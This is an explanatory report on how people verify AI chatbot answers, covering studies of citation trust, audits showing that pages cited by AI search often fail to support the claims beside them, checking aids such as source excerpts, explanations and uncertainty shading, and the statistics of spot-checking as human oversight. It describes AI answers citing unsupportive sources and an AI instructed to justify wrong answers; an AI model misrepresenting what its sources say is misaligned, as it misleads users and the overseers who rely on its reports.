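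A related source can also count against a claim by leaving out something it should mention. Suppose the traveller finds an official list of entry requirements for British visitors to Spain that doesn't include insurance. Such a list might omit insurance 5% of the time if it were mandatory and 80% of the time if it were not. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of one sixteenth and lowers the traveller's belief that insurance is mandatory from 80% to 20%. The absence of visa-free visitors from a page for visa applicants would mean very little, because nobody would expect that page to cover them. But the page's wording is a clue, because it would be odd to express a requirement for everyone as a rule that names only visa applicants.

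For the India question, this kind of evidence is probably all a checker could find, since few people would publish a page saying that no firm had set up such a fund. A global firm that committed $5 billion to India would almost certainly announce it. If a careful search had a 90% chance of finding the announcement of a real fund and a 5% chance of finding a false report of a nonexistent one, finding neither would lower belief in the BlackRock answer from 80% to about 30%. A quick search that stopped at the first page about BlackRock and India would not justify so large a drop, because it could easily have missed the announcement.

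## When people take a related source as confirmation

Links make people trust an AI answer slightly more, even though most people don't open them. Some people who do open a linked page see that it covers the right topic and wrongly conclude that it proves the claim, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Titles and openings that seem to fit

Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched 16 academics use chatbots and described an "illusion of relevance" with two causes. Many answers opened by paraphrasing the question, so people expected the rest to address it. The chatbots also listed sources whose titles or descriptions fitted the request but whose contents didn't support what the answer implied.

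One doctoral student came across a paper whose title seemed "quite relevant", but the paper didn't deal with her question. She said she couldn't have known this without checking the paper itself. She suspected that a word in her prompt had brought it up.

A postdoctoral researcher wanted papers on storytelling in participatory design, in which designers work with the people who will use the result. The AI's first answer mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph. When the second answer didn't focus on it, he reread his prompt, saw that he had written "narratives", and wondered whether he had caused the problem. He noticed only then that the first answer hadn't included any storytelling papers either.

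Visani Scozzi and colleagues compare this with ordinary conversation, where people often restate a question to check that they have understood it, giving the other person a chance to correct them. A chatbot's opening looks similar, but the answer continues without waiting for a correction and may drift from the question. One participant had learned to ignore the first paragraph of the chatbot's answers.

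A paraphrased question or a fitting title is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because wrong answers often come with both. The academics in these examples eventually realized they had been misled, but the study can't show how often people stay misled.

### Trusting the publisher's name

People may also accept an answer because they recognise the publisher it cites. Researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people about using AI for news, and one of the researchers, Nick Hagar, previewed the results at a panel. According to CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), participants scanned the citations for outlets such as the New York Times or CNN, often without clicking on them. Some called this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it.

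This reasoning skips a step. Trust in CNN carries over to the answer only if CNN reported what the answer claims.

*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* found something similar among 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, but participants didn't feel a need to check the citations. Both studies are too small to show how common this is. Hagar's participants still turned to authoritative outlets for high-stakes stories, so a familiar name wasn't always enough for them.

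People seem to care who is behind a source even when they can't see a name. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which the researchers deliberately left out the sources' identities. Participants still tried to infer how reliable each source was.

### Whether links raise trust

Interviews can't show whether a link changes what people think of an answer, because someone who already trusts the answer may mention the link only to justify that trust. Two experiments tested whether links have this effect by randomly deciding who saw them.

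In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were small numbers that revealed a web address when participants hovered over them.

For some participants, the addresses came from a Google search for the text of the answer. The researchers call these citations valid, but they didn't check whether the pages supported the answer, so some may only have been related to it. Other participants saw random addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

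People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations didn't clearly raise trust more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones. Participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. For the rest, they saw only the citation numbers and couldn't have known which sources they referred to.

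People rated answers lower when they had checked the citations. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Looking at an irrelevant address may therefore have removed the benefit of having a citation. But people may have checked because they already doubted the answer, in which case the low rating came from the doubt and not from what they found.

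Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that citations in general raise trust, because the main text doesn't directly compare all the answers with random citations to those without citations.

The other experiment was much larger. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. Participants rated each answer on five aspects of trust, using a seven-point scale.

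References raised average trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12 points. Both effects are tiny, though the sample was large enough to rule out chance. A link can sway someone who is undecided, but it doesn't make people trust an answer they distrust.

Li and Aral also tested faulty links. They prepared a second version of seven of the nine answers, with one link replaced in each, and showed three of these to each participant in the references group. The new link was broken in five of the answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. A faulty link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that could be due to chance, and the researchers conclude that people trusted the answers just as much when a link was invalid.

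This conclusion is much firmer for broken links than for irrelevant ones. The estimate for irrelevant links comes from two answers and has a margin of error of about 0.13 points. That is larger than the 0.09-point gain from having references, so an irrelevant link might have cancelled the gain without the experiment detecting it. The researchers also replaced only one link in each answer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when every link is broken or irrelevant.

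Most participants probably never saw where the faulty links led. The group with references spent about six seconds longer on each answer than the group without them, and made about one extra click for every three answers. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, participants opened no links for most answers, and six seconds is too short to read much of a page.

Google itself had got two of the answers wrong. One, about government policy to fight inflation, included measures that fight deflation (falling prices), such as cutting taxes and increasing government spending. It cited a related article about seven ways governments fight deflation, and readers could have spotted the mistake from the title alone. Yet the references clearly raised trust in this answer, as they did for only two of the other eight.

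The other answer said that tetanus boosters were recommended for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article recommended them for a much wider age range. References didn't clearly raise trust in that answer. Results for single topics are less reliable than the overall average, so the inflation result could be due to chance. Still, that result is the closest either experiment comes to showing that a related source makes people trust a wrong answer more.

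### How often cited pages fail to support a claim

In 2023, an audit by Liu and colleagues showed that the pages cited by AI search systems often didn't support the claim, which makes it risky to trust a link without opening it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, calls this the foundational audit on the subject. The systems have changed a great deal since 2023, so newer audits are a better guide to current risk.

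*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest study. It ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an overview. It used a language model to split the overviews into single claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The table shows the results for 98,020 claims.

| What the cited pages do | Share of claims | Example |
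|---|---|---|
| State the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page reports |
| Support it loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., a time that one page gives for the 2025 ceremony |
| Disagree with one another | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 according to one page and 2023 according to another |
| Contradict it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a page explains that it only loops around it |
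| Don't address it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival, but the pages name only other sellers |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, the figure news reports usually give. The true rate could be lower, because the researchers didn't collect the text of social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

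But a person who opens a single link would probably find a problem more than 11% of the time. Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page the overview cited, about eight on average, and one supporting page was usually enough. They also accepted loose support. A strict reader might call the page about the 2025 Oscars a related source, although the estimate was reasonable because another cited page gave the ceremony's usual length. Counting all loosely supported claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

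Popular Science reported that this study found 11 percent of "results" lacked support. The study counted claims, and an overview contains about 13 of them on average. In 58% of the overviews, at least one claim lacked support. The magazine also said of the 11% that readers who see only the overview can't detect the failure, but in the study this remark is about the 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicts. Someone who checked the magazine's sentence against the study's summary would find 11.0% and might well stop there. That match would be partial corroboration, because the magazine gives the right number but misstates what it counts.

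In the same study, Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources was largely independent of how accurately overviews represented them. This casts doubt on the reasoning about CNN, because a publisher's good reputation is good evidence that its page is accurate but poor evidence that the page supports the sentence beside the link.

In a more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found far worse results for health. They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

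Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8% of health claims, but their health sample had only 74 overviews and came from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used realistic medical questions, half of them longer than 31 words, which probably require more detailed answers. The two teams also used different automatic graders, and the one in the medical study was strict. Its verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases the reviewers found support that it had missed. The medical study's 56.7% figure includes a correction for this, but the correction is uncertain because it is based on so few statements.

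An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, as with the traveller's 90-day limit. Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against criteria that doctors had written, and found no link between an overview's accuracy and how well its citations supported it.

Audits of other systems also give a wide range of results:

- *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.
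- *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which read many pages and write a long report. The deep research tools' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the figure was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with web search.

These audits used different questions and graders, and newer models have replaced most of those they tested, so none of the figures is a general rate for AI answers. But the audits leave little doubt that cited pages often fail to support the claims beside them, even now that chatbots seldom invent sources.

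*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and scored separately whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the stated facts. The models had the most trouble with factual support and differed most on it. When they searched more deeply, their score for factual support fell, but the other two scores stayed about the same. A person who checked only that the links opened and led to the right topic would have missed the decline.

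The way models cite sources may explain part of the problem. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model that answers from retrieved pages and found that its decision to attach a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A citation can therefore appear beside a sentence that the model produced from something else.

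### When sources help

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of sources. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a fictional chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Half the chatbot's answers came with three links to real pages, and half came with an explanation. The table shows how often participants agreed with the chatbot.

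| What people saw | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, but sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

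As in the experiments where links simply raised trust, links also made wrong answers look better founded here. When a wrong answer had no explanation, adding sources raised people's average rating of how well the chatbot had justified it from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4. But the links also gave people a way to discover the error, and 45 participants said in written comments that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources.

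The quality of the sources probably matters a lot. Kim and colleagues found that the pages in their experiment were relevant and generally accurate, and they warn that poor sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their results therefore show the effect of good sources, which may differ from that of the average citation. The chatbot was also wrong far more often than current ones, which may have given people more reason to look at the sources.

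Even with good sources, people missed most of the chatbot's errors. When the chatbot was wrong and provided sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0% of the time and gave the chatbot's wrong answer the other 63%. Those who opened none answered correctly 24.2% of the time. People chose whether to click, so some of the gap may be because more careful people clicked more.

### Unopened, skimmed or misjudged

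People can accept a wrong claim that cites a related source in several ways. They may never open the page. They may skim it, noticing the topic or a familiar number but missing the passage that matters. Or they may read that passage and wrongly judge that it supports the claim. Knowing which of these is most common is important because making pages easier to open does not help someone who misunderstands what they read.

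The studies recorded some of these steps but not others.

| Study | Opening the page | Reading the passage | Judging whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering to see the address | Not recorded | Not recorded, only trust in the answer |
| Li and Aral | Only total clicks and time | Not recorded | Not recorded, only trust in the answer |
| Kim and colleagues | Recorded | Only total time | Not recorded, only the final answer |
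| Visani Scozzi and colleagues | Recorded on screen | Partly visible on screen | Sometimes spoken aloud |

The best-documented failure is that people don't open the source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants saw a wrong answer with sources 616 times. They opened no source 462 of those times and accepted the error in about 350 of them. They opened at least one source the other 154 times and accepted the error in about 97. From these figures, roughly 78% of the accepted errors occurred when participants had opened no source, so skimming and misjudging together can explain at most the other 22%.

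When there were no links, people accepted wrong answers about 80% of the time, so the links didn't necessarily cause those 350 errors. Most people who ignored the links would probably have believed the chatbot anyway, because its answer seemed plausible or because they had no better idea.

People may not open sources partly because it takes effort. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants could easily inspect the evidence, and they consistently used it to test what the AI had told them. This suggests that people aren't simply indifferent to evidence.

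The evidence on skimming is indirect. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question than those who didn't. A minute is enough to find one sentence on a short page but not to read three pages properly. The researchers didn't record which parts people looked at, so people could have spent that minute carefully reading the wrong paragraph instead of skimming.

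Some of those who clicked may also have opened a page that didn't include the fact that exposed the error, so reading it carefully wouldn't have helped. To get sources for the wrong answers, the researchers had asked an AI search engine why the wrong answer was correct, and a one-sided search like this tends to bring up related pages.

Only individual cases suggest that people misjudge a passage even when they read the right one. The clearest is the postdoctoral researcher who accepted a spliced quotation even with the paper open. Most of Huang and Hong's participants also failed to reject the false claim about tremor, but they may have misjudged the search results or barely read them.

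Trained people probably seldom misjudge support when they have the right passage and clear rules. Xu and colleagues had two people independently judge 100 claims against the cited material, and the two agreed almost perfectly. Fan and colleagues' postgraduates also agreed on most claims. But all of these people were assigned to judge support, and Xu's pair also had written definitions of what counted. An ordinary reader who wants a quick answer has neither the assignment nor the definitions, and could misjudge much more often.

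*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to testing how people judge a source. Participants saw AI-generated answers to questions about science news articles, such as where a study had taken place, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants judged the answers with the whole article available, and others had only the three passages a search program ranked most relevant. These two groups therefore had a related source beside each wrong answer and didn't have to look for one. But someone who accepted a wrong answer might still have only skimmed the text, so this design can't isolate misjudgement either.

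No study here separates misjudging whether a passage supports a claim from misreading the passage. A suitable experiment would show people a short passage, ask a question to check that they understood it, and then ask whether it supported a claim. The researchers would randomly vary whether the passage supported the claim, contradicted it or was merely on the same topic. The traveller, for instance, would read the insurance rule and say whom it covers. If he answered "everyone", he would have misread the rule. If he correctly answered "visa applicants" but still concluded that he needed insurance for a trip without a visa, he would have misjudged whether the rule supported that conclusion.

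## Which aids to checking work

Designers have tried to help people check AI answers by showing the source text beside the answer, adding an explanation, marking what the model is unsure about, or reminding people to verify. Showing the source text has the best record so far. AI explanations save time but can lead people to accept more errors, and marking uncertainty hasn't reliably made people more accurate.

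To judge an aid, researchers need to know how many wrong answers people catch and how many right answers they reject. Suppose people catch 40% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones, and a warning makes them reject a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have accepted, whether right or wrong. They would then catch 52% of wrong answers but reject 28% of right ones. The warning would have made them more suspicious without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

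### Source text beside the answer

Kim and colleagues found that links to good sources improved both outcomes, but most people didn't open them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people do look at the evidence. They asked 162 US adults to judge 15 answers about three articles on protecting threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were plausible but incorrect versions that the researchers had told a language model to write.

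One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last saw only an AI explanation. The table's two right-hand columns follow from each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted.

| What people saw | Average time for a correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% |
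| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, between 81% and 86%, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes. People with the explanation accepted nearly every answer, including most of the wrong ones. People with the three paragraphs caught the most wrong answers, but they also rejected more right answers than the other groups. They seem to have been more cautious in general rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

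Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers they couldn't fully confirm from three paragraphs. This would matter most for answers that summarised several parts of an article. On those answers, people with the whole article were clearly more accurate than people with the explanation and somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though the difference from the paragraphs group could be due to chance.

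The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes flagged wrong answers. Explanations from an AI with neutral instructions might have helped people more, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain its own answer may well get a similar justification.

The best aid also depends on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and people catch errors and reject right answers at the rates in the table. With the whole article, they would catch about 37 errors and reject about 85 right answers. With the paragraphs, they would catch about 40 errors but reject about 150 right answers. The extra rejections may be acceptable if rejecting an answer just means opening the full article, but not if it means discarding useful information. In practice, people would probably reject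 fewer answers if they rarely saw errors.

### Explanations written by an AI

Concern about explanations dates back to an early experiment with ChatGPT. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, making them as deceptive as possible, and half were false. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

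Participants saw the claim alone or with one of four aids. The middle column of the table is for catching ChatGPT's errors, and the last is for rejecting its right answers. People who saw the claim alone or with just the passages didn't know ChatGPT's verdict, so their figures are a baseline.

| What people saw with the claim | Judged correctly when ChatGPT was wrong | Judged incorrectly when ChatGPT was right |
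|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 39% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 54% | 21% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 35% | 13% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 56% | 27% |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% |

People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 74% and 73%. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Giving people both the explanation and the passages didn't clearly solve this, even though they spent as long on each claim as people who had only the passages.

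Reading arguments for both sides helped people resist ChatGPT's errors, but also made them reject more of its right answers. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that ranking, while its argument against gave his rank as fifth. Both sounded convincing, and some readers chose the wrong one.

These percentages come from groups of only 16 people and a much older model, so they don't show how people would do today. A newer experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found a similar problem when people saw a model's two most likely answers. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The AI had low confidence on all the questions.

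A larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind tested evidence and explanation separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers varied which parts of this output they showed people.

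The sentences of most interest were the 280 on which the assistant had low confidence. Without help, people's majority verdict was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Search results and quotations helped people when the assistant's verdict was right, and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Also showing people the assistant's verdict and confidence led them to rely on it too much.

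The best arrangement used the assistant's verdict when the assistant was confident, and otherwise left the decision to people who saw the quotations. This arrangement was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But as people became more practised, the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed people towards a verdict became harmful. A short experiment may therefore overstate how much an aid would help someone who checks answers every day.

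Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran the fact-checking experiment from the previous section that hid the sources' identities. They put two documents in the same window as an AI's verdict on a claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened a document. Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened sources far less often.

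Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Participants could use a verdict or decline it and do more research.

| Explanation shown with the documents | Wrong verdicts declined | Right verdicts declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 27% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 61% | 24% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 68% | 29% |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. But explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents (55% and 57% in the groups with explanations, compared with 83% in the group without). Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how many errors the documents helped people catch.

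### Marking uncertainty

A chatbot could also show people which answers, or which parts of an answer, are most likely to need checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) with 192 people and eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. The AI answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could open links in the answer or search Google from the same page.

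One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw red shading on uncertain words.

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Right answers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 48% | 17% |
| One score for the answer | 45% | 23% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 48% | 18% |
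| Shading on uncertain words | 43% | 11% |

No display reliably improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Shading raised overall agreement with the AI to 73%, compared with 67% in the group with no uncertainty information. Seeing that most of an answer was unshaded may have reassured people.

Shading can also miss important errors because it measures how predictable a word was to the model, not whether the claim is true. In the traveller's case, a model given the visa page might assign the word "mandatory" a very high probability. The shading would then draw his attention away from the claim he most needed to check.

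Showing people the scores for reasoning steps reduced how often they checked outside sources. They opened links for 32% of answers, compared with 56% in the group with no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may treat such scores as a substitute for outside evidence.

However, people with the step scores searched 34% of the time when the answer was wrong and only 16% of the time when it was right. The group with no uncertainty information showed no clear difference. The step scores may therefore have mostly saved people from searching when the answer was right. That would be useful, but they didn't catch more errors, probably because the questions were too hard for many of them. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

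Better uncertainty estimates might produce better results, because the scores in this experiment came from the models themselves, and models are often overconfident. In everyday conversations, expressions of uncertainty seem to make only a small difference to how people respond. Biswas and Lin found that these expressions accompanied both requests for support and disputes, with a slightly stronger link to requests for support.

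### Confidence and source labels

People say they want labels, which are simpler than shading or diagrams. Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults in the same project as their survey of 1,000 chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with no label, a confidence label, source icons, or source icons with confident or hesitant wording.

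People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount. A label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was true. The researchers had put each label on both right and wrong answers, so people who followed the labels were sometimes misled.

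Differences between the types of label were also small, and disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Labels may still be useful before then, because someone who already knows the truth no longer needs one. But the experiment measured people's impressions rather than their decisions, so it can't show whether they would have caught more wrong answers or rejected more right ones.

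People also disagreed about what confidence meant. In interviews, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it showed how closely the answer matched its source. Confidence labels were supposed to guide checking, but one woman took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

The source icons had a similar weakness, because participants saw a static screenshot and couldn't open the sources to check whether they supported the answer. Any extra trust came from seeing that sources were listed, which is weak evidence for an answer when cited pages often fail to support it.

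### Reminders and answering first

Chatbots often remind people to verify their answers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a reminder with two other aids in an experiment with 400 people. One highlighted uncertain words in the AI's advice. The other left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning.

Everyone answered each question before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. The table shows results for two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. It includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

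| Aid | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 34% |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 62% | 48% |
| Final answer left out | 63% | 42% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer helped people reject more wrong advice, but apparently also led them to reject more right advice. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, but it didn't significantly raise the share of questions people got right.

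The reminder's success also didn't carry over to a second task, in which people estimated the number of beans in a jar. There, leaving out the AI's final figure raised the share of bad advice people ignored completely from about 15% to 43%, but it also raised the share of helpful advice they ignored from 9% to 33%.

The reminder may have made people reconsider their own reasoning. It can't have worked by prompting them to consult a source, because Bo and colleagues had asked them not to use outside help. Participants saw the reminder only a few times, whereas people who use a chatbot every day may learn to ignore it.

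Making people answer first may itself reduce overreliance, but this experiment can't show by how much because every group answered first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring an initial decision reduced overreliance. The method suits reasoning problems better than questions of fact. If the traveller has no idea whether he needs insurance, his guess won't give him much reason to doubt the chatbot.

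Other designs try to make people think by questioning the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several designs for AI-assisted writing and measures missed errors and needless doubts. Few of the designs clearly differed in how often people missed errors, so making people think more doesn't guarantee they will find the errors.

Reminding people of the stakes can also reduce reliance on AI. In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with money at stake asked for less advice and overrode it more often. The AI was nearly always wrong, though, and the same caution could do harm with a chatbot that is usually right.

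### Lessons in checking

Training could help people with any chatbot, even one that offers no checking aids. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) tested an AI workshop by giving students a science task with AI answers. After accepting a vaguely worded prompt, students who had taken the workshop asked follow-up questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who hadn't.

The effect on judgement was less clear. Students in both groups judged answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and this advantage was larger among trained students, so the workshop may have helped most when the prompt was already specific. The accuracy scores also combine wrong answers caught with right answers accepted, so they don't show whether students got better at catching wrong answers.

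Researchers have studied lessons in lateral reading for longer, mostly with ordinary websites. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, summarises research in which such lessons improved people's strategies and accuracy. But learners still relied on weak signs of credibility afterwards and needed help judging a source's expertise.

These lessons deal mainly with who is behind a source, so they would do little to help the traveller with the visa page. A lesson on AI answers could have students compare a claim with a passage and say which parts the passage supports.

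### Showing the right passage

Of these aids, only those that show source text put the evidence for a claim in front of people, which saves them from opening a page and finding the relevant part. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted this, preferably as excerpts that showed exactly what the chatbot had taken from a source. But people still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and the program may have picked one that is only related to it.

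*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a tool that illustrates this risk. It finds the three paragraphs that best match an answer's wording and bolds the shared words. If the traveller used such a tool to check whether travel insurance was mandatory, it might find the visa page's insurance rule and bold "travel insurance". It wouldn't bold "visa applicants", the words that show why the rule doesn't apply to him, because the claim doesn't contain them.

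People can still catch errors when given such passages. Irons and colleagues chose paragraphs in much the same way, so a wrong answer came with paragraphs that resembled it but didn't support it. People caught 81% of these errors. But some were easy to spot, such as an answer that placed a Scottish study in Canada. It is probably harder to notice that a rule applies to the wrong group of people.

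Passages can also leave out part of the evidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages included at least one of the sentences needed to judge the claim for 93% of claims, but all of those sentences for only 81.5%. People therefore saw only some of the evidence for about one claim in nine. They were less accurate when evidence was missing.

One participant had to judge whether the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. The participant found only "a couple" of tours in the passages but still called the claim true. ChatGPT's explanation, that the evidence didn't support the number, was correct. The participant had confirmed only part of the claim, that the band toured, and accepted the number without evidence.

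Si and colleagues also examined why people who had both passages and a correct explanation sometimes reached the wrong verdict. In 38% of these cases they had misinterpreted the evidence, and in 29% there wasn't enough of it. This is a rare indication of how often people go wrong with the evidence in front of them, but it covers only a small group, and "misinterpreted" could mean that they misread a passage or misjudged what it proved.

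A program could check the passages and warn people about unsupported claims, but such programs are unreliable too. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested Reddit Answers, a search tool that quotes users' comments in its replies. One automatic checker flagged 28.8% of 2,000 claims as unsupported, another flagged 11.0%, and both flagged only 8.7%. Either checker could give people false confidence in an unsupported claim or make them reject a supported one.

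A more promising aid might highlight what the passage leaves unconfirmed instead of the words that match. For the traveller, it would show the insurance rule and point out that the rule applies to visa applicants, while the claim is about someone who needs no visa. Researchers could test this by showing people right and wrong claims with either supporting or merely related passages, and comparing this aid with one that only bolds matching words. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

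## What this means for spot-checking as human oversight

Spot-checking means checking a small share of an AI system's outputs and using the results to judge the rest. It can show roughly how often the system is wrong, if people choose the outputs at random and usually notice the errors in them. It does much less to stop individual errors, because no one checks most of the wrong outputs.

What a missed error costs depends on who is checking and who relies on the result. People check AI in three main arrangements.

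| Arrangement | Example | What happens if the check misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| Users check their own answers | The traveller looks up whether he needs insurance | He acts on the wrong answer |
| Professionals sign off AI work | A lawyer signs a brief that a chatbot helped to write | Clients, courts or patients rely on it, partly because of the signature |
| Raters judge answers to train or evaluate a model | A contractor marks a chatbot's answer as correct | Developers may reward the error in training or overstate the model's accuracy |

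Unlike the traveller's mistake, which affects one trip, a rater's mistake can affect everyone who uses the model. But developers combine many ratings, so a single mistake has little effect unless other raters make it too.

### How many checks it takes

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong and d the catch rate. A random check finds an error only if the output is wrong and the checker notices, which has a probability of p × d. The chance that n checks all find nothing is (1 − pd)^n, so

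chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − pd)^n.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that checkers never mistake a right output for a wrong one. The table shows how many checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Checks needed if d = 100% | Checks needed if d = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 373 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,497 |

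As a model improves, its errors become rarer, so people need more checks to find one. Dividing 3 by pd gives nearly the same numbers and works as a rough estimate.

People can easily forget to account for the errors that checkers miss. A manager whose staff check 149 outputs and find no errors might conclude that fewer than 2% of all outputs are wrong. But if the staff catch only 40% of the errors in the outputs they check, they would have a 30% chance of finding none even if 2% of outputs were wrong, and their result would be consistent with an error rate of about 5%.

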